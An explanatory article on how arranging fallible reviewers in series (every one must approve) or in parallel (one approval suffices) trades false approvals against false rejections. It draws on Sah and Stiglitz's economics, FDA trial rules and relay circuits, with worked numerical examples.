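# Serial and Parallel Review: How the Arrangement of Reviewers Trades False Approvals Against False Rejections

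## The two mistakes a reviewer can make

Serial and parallel review are two ways to combine several reviewers' decisions about whether something may go ahead. Serial review requires every reviewer to approve, while parallel review requires only one approval. Drug regulators, banks, academic journals and space agencies all rely on reviews of this general kind, and their reviewers are sometimes wrong. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, when they asked how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they noted that their problem resembles the problems of how a relay network performs when its components sometimes fail and how juries reach verdicts.

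The theory begins with a single reviewer, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The FDA cannot directly observe whether a drug works, so it relies on clinical trials, whose results depend partly on chance. If it lets an ineffective drug onto the market, it makes a false approval. If it turns away a drug that works, it makes a false rejection. More generally, a false approval lets a bad item through and a false rejection stops a good one, whether the item is a drug, a payment, a research project or a rocket launch. "Good" means only that someone who knew all the facts would let the item go ahead, and "bad" means that the same person would stop it.

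Nobody knows all the facts. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, attributed this partly to limited time and effort, which usually allow a person to extract only some of the relevant information from raw material that is itself incomplete. People also make poor use of the information they have. Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, observed that rules of thumb fail most often in situations unlike those in which people developed them, and that people can also fail to recognise such situations. Reviewers can make these mistakes in good faith. In the basic theory, they all want the same outcome and differ only in what they have seen and how they interpreted it.

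Sah and Stiglitz summarize all these sources of error in two numbers. A reviewer approves a good item with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. The reviewer therefore falsely rejects a good item with probability 1 − p1 and falsely approves a bad one with probability p2. They assume that p1 is greater than p2 and that both lie strictly between 0 and 1. A reviewer with equal rates would approve good and bad items equally often, and one with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0 would never err.

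A clinical trial can also be treated as a reviewer. Designers usually limit the chance that an ineffective drug passes to 2.5%, then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*). Such a trial has p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.025.

### One reviewer and 1,000 items

Suppose 1,000 items come up for review, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. One reviewer, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.2, looks at all of them. On average the results are these:

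| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad items | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The reviewer makes 90 false rejections and 20 false approvals, which is competent by most standards. The reviewer approves nine in ten good items and rejects four in five bad ones. Bad items make up 10% of all items before review and 2.4% of those approved.

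The reviewer's rejections are much less reliable. Of the 170 rejected items, only 80, or 47%, are bad, so a rejected item is still slightly more likely to be good than bad. This happens because only 100 of the original thousand items were bad. The reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a bad item as a good one (0.8 against 0.1), so a rejection multiplies the odds that an item is bad by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9. Had half the items been bad, the same reviewer with the same two approval rates would have rejected 400 bad items and 50 good ones, and 89% of the rejected items would have been bad.

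People can easily confuse the chance that the reviewer rejects a bad item (80%) with the chance that a rejected item is bad (47%). The first describes the reviewer, while the second also depends on the share of incoming items that are bad. Anyone deciding what to do with a rejected item needs the second.

### Stricter standards and better evidence

A reviewer who approves too many bad items can demand stronger evidence before approving. This reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, because good and bad items can produce the same evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their simplified example, normal eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. If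 a doctor calls every eye above some cut-off in that range diseased, some eyes will be misclassified wherever the cut-off is. Moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Their figures for breast-cancer screening, also illustrative, show that preventing a few false approvals can cause many false rejections. A radiologist either clears a woman, which counts as approval, or calls her back for further tests. If the radiologist calls back every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, the screening catches 80 of every 100 cancers and calls back 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers but calls back 50 of every 100 healthy women. The chance of clearing a woman with cancer (p2) falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the chance of clearing a healthy woman (p1) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, then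 among 1,000 women the lower cut-off finds one or two more cancers and calls back 297 more healthy women.

The reviewer of the 1,000 items faces the same choice. If the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad items, with the curve for bad items centered lower, then raising the standard until p2 is 0.1 lowers p1 to 0.8. False approvals fall from 20 to 10, and false rejections rise from 90 to 180. This is still far better than keeping the old standard and rejecting half of the approved items at random, which would also reduce false approvals to 10 but would raise false rejections to 495.

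Only better evidence lowers both errors at once, because it reduces the overlap between the two curves. Swets and colleagues recommend statistical prediction rules, which weight each fact about a case by how well it predicted the outcome in past cases. In drug testing, the usual way to get better evidence is to run a larger trial. If better evidence raised the reviewer's p1 to 0.95 and lowered p2 to 0.1, there would be 45 false rejections and 10 false approvals, fewer of each than before.

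But better evidence is expensive. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of 30 million to 150 million dollars for a single pivotal trial, the kind of trial on which an approval is based. Larger trials also expose more patients to treatments that may do nothing for them, and Montazerhodjat and Lo give this as a principal reason why designers do not keep adding patients. The cost of evaluation is central to Sah and Stiglitz's theory. They note that if evaluation were free, an organisation could easily select projects without error, and how it arranged its reviewers would hardly matter.

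### What each mistake costs

Whether the stricter standard is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a good project brings a profit, z1, and a bad one brings a loss, z2, so a false rejection forgoes z1 and a false approval incurs z2. The cost ratio is the harm of one false approval divided by the harm of one false rejection, which in this model is z2 divided by z1. With a cost ratio of 5, it is worth turning away up to five good items to stop one bad one.

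In the running example, the stricter standard prevents 10 false approvals and adds 90 false rejections, so it reduces total harm only if the cost ratio is above 9. Measured in units of one false rejection, total harm falls from 490 to 380 at a cost ratio of 20, but rises from 130 to 200 at a cost ratio of 2. The threshold also depends on the share of bad items. If 500 of the 1,000 items were bad, the stricter standard would prevent 50 false approvals and add 50 false rejections, so it would reduce total harm at any cost ratio above 1.

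At some cost ratios the reviewer is no use. The reviewer rejects 90 good items and 80 bad ones, so if the cost ratio is below 90/80, or about 1.1, approving everything does less harm than following the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer approves 810 good items and 20 bad ones, so if the cost ratio is above 810/20, or 40.5, even the approved items are too dangerous to let through. Justifying any approval would then take better evidence than a single reviewer of this quality provides, or another opinion.

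In drug approval, the relative harm of the two mistakes can vary widely within one agency's work. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both harms from US data on the burden of disease in 2010, then calculated the chance of approving an ineffective drug that would minimise expected harm. For pancreatic cancer it was 27.9%, more than ten times the conventional 2.5%, because a useless drug does those patients little harm compared with being denied a useful one. The figure was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease, but only 1.2% for prostate cancer, where the convention is too lax. These results are only as good as the estimates of harm behind them. The model also assumes the worst case, in which every ineffective drug has side effects. That assumption ought to lower the thresholds, so it may explain some of the strictness on prostate cancer, but it strengthens the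 case for a high threshold for pancreatic cancer.

They add that the convention came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where a factory loses some sound goods when it wrongly rejects them. The people affected by a decision also differ in how they weigh the two mistakes. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer may care less about dangerous side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits.

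### The labels "Type I" and "Type II"

Much of the literature calls the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but authors attach the labels in opposite ways. For Sah and Stiglitz, a Type I error is rejecting a good project and a Type II error is approving a bad one. For Montazerhodjat and Lo, a Type I error is approving an ineffective therapy. A reader who applies one paper's definitions to the other will reverse its conclusions about the two errors.

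A Type I error can be either a false approval or a false rejection, depending on the starting assumption. In statistics, it means rejecting a null hypothesis, the assumption a test starts from, when that assumption is true. Drug trials start by assuming that the drug does nothing, so a Type I error is a false approval, while factory inspection starts by assuming that a batch is acceptable, so a Type I error is a false rejection. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide for users of the company's statistical software, also calls the Type I error in inspection the "producer's risk", since the producer loses a sound batch, and the Type II error the "consumer's risk".

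Even within one field, "Type I error" can have opposite meanings. Williams (2018), in a newspaper column about the FDA, used it for the rejection or delay of a safe and effective drug, while Montazerhodjat and Lo, discussing the same agency, use it for the opposite error. "False positive" is also ambiguous. In a drug trial a positive result is a reason to approve, whereas in cancer screening it is a reason not to give the all-clear. The names false approval and false rejection avoid this ambiguity because they refer to what happened to the item.

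### From one reviewer to several

Another way to deal with a fallible verdict is to ask for more than one. The FDA historically relied on two successful trials before it approved a drug. Prasad and Makary, who were senior FDA officials when they wrote, calculate that the second trial cuts an inert substance's chance of false approval from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because both trials would have to succeed by chance. A drug that works also has to succeed in both trials. If it has an 80% chance of success in each and the results are independent, it will fail at least one of them 36% of the time.

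In February 2026 they announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence of other kinds would become the default. Practice had already moved that way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies supporting a new approval was one. But leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September 2026 against making a single trial a rigid default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

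Stiglitz pointed out that the arrangement of an organisation's decision-makers matters as well as their number. The same is true of drug trials. Requiring a drug to succeed in both of two trials protects patients from useless drugs. If success in either were enough, the same two trials would let through more useless drugs than a single trial would, and more useful ones too. How should an organisation combine the decisions of reviewers who sometimes approve bad items and sometimes reject good ones?

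## Reviewers in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz came to this question by asking whether a market economy makes different mistakes from an economy run by a bureaucracy. The well-known Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem implied that the two need not differ much, since it held that a competitive capitalist economy and a decentralised socialist one would behave in essentially the same way if both used prices. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) objected that the models behind the theorem left out the most important differences. In the economics of the time, a manager looked up the right technique in a book of blueprints, at no cost, and never made a mistake.

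Once managers can make mistakes, the two economies produce different results. If one firm in a market turns down a profitable idea for a new product, another may take it up, but if a single bureau that decides for the whole economy turns it down, nobody uses it. Sah gives the example of photocopying, where almost all the major office-equipment companies saw no attractive market, but Xerox did. He also mentions Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two journals rejected before one of them accepted it. Such examples make the market look a little better than it is, because bad ideas get a second chance too, and few people remember the ones that failed after a second firm took them up.

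Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modeled this contrast in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, earlier versions of which circulated in 1984 and 1985. They called the market-like arrangement (parallel review) a polyarchy and the bureaucratic one (series review) a hierarchy, and compared the two to relay circuits wired in parallel and in series.

### Two firms and two bureaus

Each arrangement has two reviewers. In the hierarchy, a lower bureau looks at every project, discards those it rejects and forwards the rest to a higher bureau, which makes the final decision. In the polyarchy, each project arrives at random at one of two firms. The project goes ahead if that firm approves it. Otherwise it moves to the other firm, which may still approve it. Neither firm looks at the same project twice, and neither knows whether the other has already rejected a project it receives.

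A reviewer approves a project with probability p(x), where x is the profit the project would bring. Sah and Stiglitz call p(x) the screening function and assume that it rises with x. The approval rates p1 and p2 are the values of p(x) for a good project and a bad one. All reviewers have the same screening function, whether they work in series or in parallel.

A project in series review needs two approvals in a row, so its chance of acceptance is p², where p is short for p(x). A project in parallel review is accepted if the first firm approves it, with probability p, or if the first firm rejects it and the other approves it, with probability (1 − p)p. These probabilities add up to p(2 − p), which equals 1 − (1 − p)², or one minus the chance that both firms reject the project. A project that has an even chance with each reviewer therefore has a 25% chance of acceptance in series and a 75% chance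 in parallel. For two reviewers with different approval rates, Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, multiply the rates for series review, and for parallel review they add the rates and subtract the product.

The two arrangements' approval probabilities differ by p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p). This gap is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A project that almost every reviewer would approve, or almost every reviewer would reject, therefore has about the same chance of approval under either arrangement. If reviewers never made mistakes, p would always be 0 or 1 and the gap would be zero for every project.

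For any project that a reviewer might either approve or reject, however, the gap is positive. Parallel review therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones than serial review does, "no matter how one defines good and bad projects", as Sah and Stiglitz put it. They explain this by imagining each arrangement with only its first reviewer. Both would then approve the same share of projects. Adding the other firm can only add approvals, and adding the higher bureau can only remove them.

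In the running example, with 900 good items and 100 bad ones and reviewers who have p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.2, the results are these:

| | False rejections | False approvals | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Two in series | 171 | 4 | 1,830 |
| Two in parallel | 9 | 36 | 1,170 |

Series review cuts false approvals by four-fifths but nearly doubles false rejections, while parallel review cuts false rejections by nine-tenths but nearly doubles false approvals. Parallel review also takes much less work here, because its second reviewer checks only the 170 items the first rejected, whereas the second reviewer in series checks the 830 the first approved.

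The two arrangements also differ in what they reject. Series review rejects 267 items, of which 171 (64%) are good, while parallel review rejects 73, of which 9 (12%) are good. Someone whose item is rejected in series therefore has better grounds for complaint than someone whose item is rejected in parallel, where both reviewers must have turned it down.

Two reviewers in series also do better than one reviewer with a stricter standard, because the second opinion adds evidence. The reviewer who raised the standard until p2 fell to 0.1 made 180 false rejections and 10 false approvals, more of each than two ordinary reviewers make in series.

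### Items that split the reviewers

Suppose that both reviewers look at every item, even when one verdict would settle the matter. The extra reviews change nothing about which items go ahead, but they show where the two arrangements part:

| | Both approve | Reviewers split | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 729 | 162 | 9 |
| Bad items | 4 | 32 | 64 |

Under either arrangement, an item with two approvals goes ahead and an item with two rejections stops. The arrangements differ only on the 194 split items, which one reviewer approved and the other rejected. Series review stops all of them, and parallel review lets all of them go ahead. Series review is therefore better if split items do more harm than good on average, and parallel review is better if they do more good than harm.

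Sah and Stiglitz explain their result this way: the two arrangements differ only on items that split the reviewers. The gap between the arrangements is therefore the chance of a split, 2p(1 − p), which in the example is 0.18 for a good item and 0.32 for a bad one. A bad item is nearly twice as likely to split the reviewers, but 84% of the split items are good because good items are much more common. Approving all the split items lets through 162 good ones and 32 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is below 162/32, or about 5.1.

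The same calculation gives Sah and Stiglitz's profit formula. Let a be the share of good projects, z1 the profit from a good one and z2 the loss from a bad one. The expected profit per project in parallel review, minus the expected profit per project in series review, is

2 × [a × z1 × p1(1 − p1) − (1 − a) × z2 × p2(1 − p2)].

The term before the minus sign is the organisation's gain from good projects that split the reviewers, and the term after it is the loss from bad projects that split them. Parallel review is favoured more when good projects are more common, when they bring larger gains, or when bad projects cause smaller losses.

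The argument assumes that the organisation should follow the reviewers when they agree. Sah and Stiglitz defend this by pointing out that there would otherwise be no reason to ask them. In the example, the organisation should follow two approvals if the cost ratio is below 729/4 (about 182) and two rejections if it is above 9/64 (about 0.14). A single reviewer was worth following only when the ratio was between 1.1 and 40.5, so adding a second makes review useful for much more dangerous and much less dangerous items.

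Total harm with a single reviewer is always exactly halfway between the totals for the two arrangements, because the average of p² and p(2 − p) is p. At a cost ratio of 20, total harm, in units of one false rejection, is 251 in series, 490 with one reviewer and 729 in parallel. At a cost ratio of 2 the order reverses, with 179 in series, 130 with one reviewer and 81 in parallel. If reviews cost nothing, one of the two arrangements therefore always does at least as well as a single reviewer, but an organisation that picks the wrong one would do better with only one reviewer.

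### Strict reviewers and lenient reviewers

The formula simplifies when a × z1 equals (1 − a) × z2, so that approving every project would bring neither a profit nor a loss. This happens, for instance, when half the projects are good and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns. The difference then has the same sign as p1(1 − p1) − p2(1 − p2), which factorises into (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2). Since p1 is greater than p2, parallel review is more profitable if p1 + p2 is less than 1, which means that a reviewer rejects good projects (1 − p1) more often than he approves bad ones (p2).

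With 500 good items, 500 bad ones and a cost ratio of 1, total harm is the number of mistakes. The usual reviewers are somewhat lenient, approving 20% of bad items and rejecting only 10% of good ones. They make 115 mistakes in series and 185 in parallel. If both adopt the stricter standard, approving 80% of good items (p1 = 0.8) and 10% of bad ones (p2 = 0.1), they make 185 mistakes in series and 115 in parallel. The better arrangement offsets the reviewers' leniency or strictness. Parallel review gives an item what Sah calls a "second chance", which helps when strict reviewers reject many good items. Series review adds a "second hurdle", which helps when lenient reviewers approve many bad ones.

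The dividing line between serial and parallel review shifts when good and bad projects are not equally common or the stakes are unequal. As good projects become scarcer, or losses from bad ones grow, parallel review is better over a narrower range of reviewer error rates. That range disappears as the share of good projects approaches zero.

Comparing economies in the 1984 version, Sah and Stiglitz judged that the conditions favouring polyarchies appear more plausible. The formula alone does not settle this, because they also believed that unprofitable ideas usually outnumber profitable ones, and with fixed error rates that favours series review. Part of their case is that reviewers may be strict. In one model, they let profits vary continuously instead of sorting projects into good and bad, and assumed that p(x) is a straight line and that profits are spread symmetrically around zero. Parallel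 review was then more profitable whenever a reviewer approved the average project less than half the time. Venture capitalists who turn down most of the proposals they read may fit that description, but the reviewers in the running example, who approve 83% of what they see, do not. In the 1985 version, Sah and Stiglitz warned against changing one number while holding the others fixed, since reviewers who face worse projects are likely to become stricter.

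Sah and Stiglitz also addressed the objection that a hierarchy can never do worse than a polyarchy, because it can always let its units decide for themselves, whereas independent firms cannot turn themselves into a hierarchy. They answered that the right to intervene brings an obligation to intervene when circumstances call for it, and a need to gather the information to do so. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make a hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy. This applies beyond socialist planning. If a head office lets either of two divisions approve a project but steps in whenever it dislikes the choice, it has kept a veto, and its projects still have to pass two reviewers in series.

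### More than two reviewers

With n reviewers, the chance of approval is pⁿ in series and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in parallel. The running example then gives:

| Reviewers | False rejections in series | False approvals in series | False rejections in parallel | False approvals in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 171 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 244 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 49 |
| 4 | 310 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 59 |

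Each added reviewer removes most of the remaining false approvals in series, or most of the remaining false rejections in parallel. Soon few of those errors are left to remove, but the other kind keeps increasing. Seven reviewers in series who each approve nine in ten good items will together reject more than half of all good items, even though each reviewer seems reasonable individually. With enough reviewers, series review rejects almost everything and parallel review approves almost everything.

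The two arrangements also take different amounts of work. Sah and Stiglitz calculate that an item goes through (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) reviews on average in series, and (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p in parallel. For the 1,000 items, four reviewers would carry out about 3,220 reviews in series and about 1,295 in parallel. Parallel review takes less work here because most of the items are good, and a good item usually needs only one review in parallel but keeps passing from one reviewer to the next in series. If reviewers approve fewer than half of the good items and fewer than half of the bad ones, series review takes less work, because most items drop out early.

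An organisation can also combine the two arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz consider several hierarchies in parallel, each with its own layers of approval, and say that this corresponds loosely to a market economy, in which large firms are themselves bureaucracies. With m such hierarchies of n reviewers each, the chance of approval is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. Suppose the 1,000 items go to a pair of reviewers in series, and the 267 that fail there go to another such pair. The result is 32 false rejections and 8 false approvals, compared with 90 and 20 for a single reviewer. The first pair rejects nearly all the bad items but also many good ones, and the second pair recovers most of those good ones while approving only about four more bad items. This takes about 2,270 reviews. Repeating the pattern on a larger scale would reduce both mistakes further but require still more reviews.

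### When one more veto pays

Organisations often respond to a bad approval by adding another reviewer who can say no. Whether this helps depends on which items the new reviewer would stop. Suppose there are already n reviewers in series. Of the good items, a fraction p1ⁿ reach the new reviewer, who rejects a fraction 1 − p1 of them. Of the bad items, a fraction p2ⁿ get that far, and the new reviewer rejects a fraction 1 − p2. The extra veto reduces total harm if the bad items it stops, multiplied by the cost ratio, outweigh the good items it stops. This requires

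cost ratio > (good share/bad share) × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)) × (p1/p2)ⁿ.

In the running example, (good share/bad share) is 9, (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) is 1/8 and p1/p2 is 4.5. The thresholds are then as follows:

| Veto | Items reviewed | Good items stopped | Bad items stopped | Pays if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 90 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Second | 830 | 81 | 16 | 5.1 |
| Third | 733 | 73 | 3.2 | 22.8 |
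| Fourth | 657 | 66 | 0.6 | 102.5 |

The threshold for the first veto is the familiar one for a single reviewer. The threshold for the second veto is the same as the one between series and parallel review, because a single reviewer lies halfway between those two arrangements.

Each threshold is 4.5 times the one before, because a reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a good item as a bad one. Every approval therefore multiplies the odds that an item is good by 4.5. Those odds are 9 to 1 at the start, 40.5 to 1 after one approval and about 182 to 1 after two. The third reviewer is as accurate as the first but sees almost no bad items, and so rejects about 23 good items for every bad one. If the reviewers were better at telling good items from bad, p1/p2 would be larger and bad items would become rare after fewer approvals.

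Requiring a second successful trial of a drug is an extra veto of this kind. A conventional trial, with p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.025, is 32 times as likely to pass a drug that works as one that does not. If half of the drugs that enter such trials work, one trial is worth requiring when the cost ratio is above about 0.2, and a second only when it is above about 6.6. Equally good reviewers may well need two trials to approve a drug for a mild illness but only one for a fatal illness.

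The corresponding rule for parallel review is to give items that n reviewers have all rejected one more chance if the cost ratio is below (good share/bad share) × (p1/p2) × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))ⁿ. In the example, this threshold is 40.5 for the first reviewer, 5.1 for the second and 0.6 for the third. It falls quickly because two rejections are enough to change the pile from mostly good to mostly bad. A third reviewer would approve 8 more good items and 13 more bad ones.

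These thresholds leave out the cost of reviews. Suppose that each review costs a tenth as much as a false rejection. A second veto is then worthwhile only if the cost ratio is above 10.3, rather than 5.1, because it adds 830 reviews. A second chance adds 170 reviews and is worthwhile only if the ratio is below 4. Between 4 and 10.3, a single reviewer is the best of the three options. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz find that costlier reviews reduce the best number of reviewers in either arrangement. When the mix of projects is better, the best number is lower in series but higher in parallel.

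### What the model assumes

All these formulas assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Among good items, and separately among bad items, one reviewer's approval must not change the probability that the next reviewer approves. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, there would be no split items, and both arrangements would produce the same 90 false rejections and 20 false approvals as a single reviewer. Csaszar and Eklund also assume independence and note that relaxing it changes the algebra. The assumption is no safer for machines than for people. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies Sah and Stiglitz's screening problem for AI agents that decide, for example, whether to merge a piece of code.

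Each reviewer's error rates are also fixed, whether the reviewer works alone, in series or in parallel, and whether or not someone else has looked first. Stiglitz states the main result only for reviewers who apply the same standard in both arrangements. If reviewers in parallel became strict enough to make up for the lack of a further check, parallel review might no longer approve more bad items than series review.

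The reviewers pass on only a yes or a no. Suppose one reviewer thinks a first item is excellent and the other has a slight doubt about it, while one thinks a second item is barely acceptable and the other thinks it is dangerous. Each item gets one yes and one no, so the organisation has to treat them alike, although two people who talked for five minutes would probably approve the first and reject the second. Sah and Stiglitz accept this as a simplification of a real difficulty, which is that people form judgements from many observations and prior beliefs they cannot fully explain or pass on. But real reviewers can usually pass on something, and when they can, the comparison between series and parallel review understates what two people could achieve together.

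Finally, the organisation can take on any number of projects, and the profit from one does not depend on the others. By contrast, a foundation with money for only 700 grants would have to turn down some approved applications under either arrangement, because two reviewers in series would approve 733 and two in parallel 927. To approve the same number, reviewers in parallel have to set a higher standard than reviewers in series. The better arrangement is then the one that fills the available places with more good projects.

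The model makes so many simplifications that it may not describe any real organisation. Herding, office politics or bad judgement could easily outweigh the effect of the voting rule. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test, covering more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions at 609 mutual funds. Csaszar used fund descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research company, to work out how many managers had to agree. He estimated the funds' mistakes from the later returns on the stocks that each fund bought and those that it could have bought but did not. As the model predicts, funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer false approvals and made more false rejections.

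Csaszar regards this as a demanding test because stock returns are so close to random that one would hardly expect a fund's organisation to affect them. The test supports the direction of the effects but not the exact formulas. The funds' voting rules also weren't assigned at random. A cautious fund may both require its managers to agree and hire managers who reject investments more often, so the voting rule may explain only part of the pattern.

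## Telling series from parallel in real procedures

An organisation chart does not show whether reviewers work in series or in parallel. A chart with a manager above an analyst fits at least three procedures: the manager can block projects the analyst approves, rescue projects the analyst rejects, or do both. A manager who can only block projects is in series with the analyst, and one who can only rescue them is in parallel. A manager who looks at everything and can do both makes the same mistakes as a single reviewer, because the analyst's opinion does not affect the outcome.

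Telling such procedures apart requires asking what happens to an item when the reviewers disagree and what happens if nobody acts. Both questions are easiest to understand in electrical circuits, where much of the theory began.

### Relays that fail to close or fail to open

A relay is a switch that an electrical signal opens or closes. It can stick open, so that no current flows when it should, or stick closed, so that current flows when it should not. When two relays are in series, current has to pass through both, so if one sticks closed the other can still stop the current, but if one sticks open no current flows. When they are in parallel, current can take either path, so if one sticks open the other can still carry the current, but if one sticks closed the current keeps flowing.

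Drăgoi and Beiu (2019), in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*, build their networks from the same two formulas that describe a hierarchy and a polyarchy. Here p is the chance that a relay closes, and closing corresponds to approval.

Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that enough relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable each relay is. They did this by taking a small network and replacing each relay with a copy of the whole network. In theory, the same method works for reviewers. Two pairs, each in series, with the second pair reviewing whatever the first rejects, made 32 false rejections and 8 false approvals. Replacing each of those four reviewers with a copy of the whole arrangement would take sixteen reviewers and leave about 5 false rejections and 1 false approval.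 This depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently, which is less plausible for sixteen colleagues than for relays.

Which fault matters more depends on what the circuit is for. Safety circuits must cut the power to a dangerous machine, so the dangerous fault is a contact that does not open, according to Electronic Specifier's *Relays in safety-related control systems*. That favours series wiring. Power companies use relays to detect network faults and trip a circuit breaker. Patel, Ananthan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Electrical Switchgear Protection and Control Scheme Design Techniques* that two relays in parallel are more likely to trip the breaker when there is a network fault, but also more likely to trip it when there is none. Wiring them in series makes both less likely.

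In the breaker circuit, however, closing a relay turns the power off. Two relays in parallel can each approve a trip or, equivalently, veto the continued supply of power. Shannon (1938) gave the rules for such circuits in pairs. For example, two closed circuits in parallel make a closed circuit, and two open circuits in series make an open one. Swapping "open" with "closed" and "series" with "parallel" turns one rule into the other. One therefore has to say which action counts as going ahead before classifying a procedure as series or parallel.

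### The disagreement test

Once the action is clear, suppose that one reviewer approves an item and the other rejects it. If the organisation follows its reviewers whenever they agree, and always treats the same split in the same way, there are only four possibilities:

| A approves, B rejects | A rejects, B approves | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Series |
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Parallel |
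| Goes ahead | Stops | A decides and B advises |
| Stops | Goes ahead | B decides and A advises |

The last two rows cover a boss who can overrule a subordinate in either direction and an expert whose warnings the boss can ignore. A chain of vetoes looks similar on a chart, since the boss comes last in both. But in a chain of vetoes, the boss cannot reverse a subordinate's rejection.

Practice can differ from the written rules. A minister who has never approved anything against the safety adviser's objection has in effect given the adviser a veto, while a formal veto that nobody dares to use works only as advice. Past disagreements are therefore better evidence than the rulebook, provided that somebody recorded them. Minutes that record only the final decision hide splits, and a majority vote among machines can do the same. According to NASA, the computer on the Saturn V rocket ran three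 copies of each part of its logic and used the majority's output, while a "disagreement detector" signalled to the ground whenever the copies differed. Without that signal, the vote could have hidden a dead copy, and a fault in either of the other two would then have produced a wrong output.

Some procedures produce no final decision. Patel and colleagues warn about three-relay designs in which each of the two remaining relays can open or close the breaker alone when the third is out of service. If their outputs conflict, one may repeatedly close the breaker after the other opens it, until they damage it. Two managers who can each start or cancel a project alone are in much the same position.

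### What happens if nobody acts

Sah and Stiglitz normally assume that a project goes ahead only if somebody approves it. They also consider the opposite default, where it goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. If both units must veto a project to stop it, it stops with probability (1 − p)² and goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)², exactly as if either unit could approve it. If one veto is enough, the project goes ahead with probability p², exactly as if both units had to approve it. A procedure that uses vetoes can therefore be either series or parallel, depending on how many vetoes it takes to stop an item.

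The equivalence holds only if coordination costs nothing. When either of two independent firms can approve a project, a firm can reject it without telling anyone. When it takes vetoes from both bureaus to stop a project, the lower bureau has to tell the higher one what it has rejected. When one veto is enough, each unit has to tell the others about its vetoes, or they may carry on with a stopped project. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that independent firms may have an advantage where such messages are expensive.

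The equivalence also assumes that every reviewer reaches a decision on every item. In the running example, both rules then give 171 false rejections and 4 false approvals. Suppose instead that each of the two reviewers never reviews a tenth of the items, chosen at random. If both must approve, silence counts as a rejection, and there are 310 false rejections and 3 false approvals. If either can object, silence counts as an approval, and there are 155 false rejections and 8 false approvals.

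Patel and colleagues describe another way to handle silence. In one of their series designs, extra wiring bypasses a relay that is out of service, so the remaining relay can trip the breaker alone. This has the same effect as counting the missing relay as an approval, except that the breaker does not trip if both are missing. An organisation does something similar when it accepts one signature while the other signatory is on leave.

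The person or machine that combines the verdicts can also fail. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, treated error as an essential part of how a machine works. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, places this idea at the start of the modern theory of redundancy. But Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, pointed out that unreliable parts would also have to take the vote, so the machine would need majority votes on its majority votes, and so on. Von Neumann still found ways to build reliable machines, though one of Shannon's examples uses 60,000 times as many parts. An office has a similar weakness. If projects go ahead unless somebody objects, a project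 can be approved because a clerk lost an objection.

### Same time, same task

The distinction between series and parallel review does not depend on timing, although in everyday speech people who work "in parallel" work at the same time. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) notes that Moore and Shannon assumed that all the relays in a network switch simultaneously. This includes relays in series. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, by contrast, the second firm sees a project only after the first has rejected it. Downer's examples of backups include aircraft engines that all run at once and generators that stay idle until the main supply fails. Both are parallel arrangements if one working unit is enough. Whether two radiologists read a mammogram together or in turn does not determine whether one of them alone can recall the patient.

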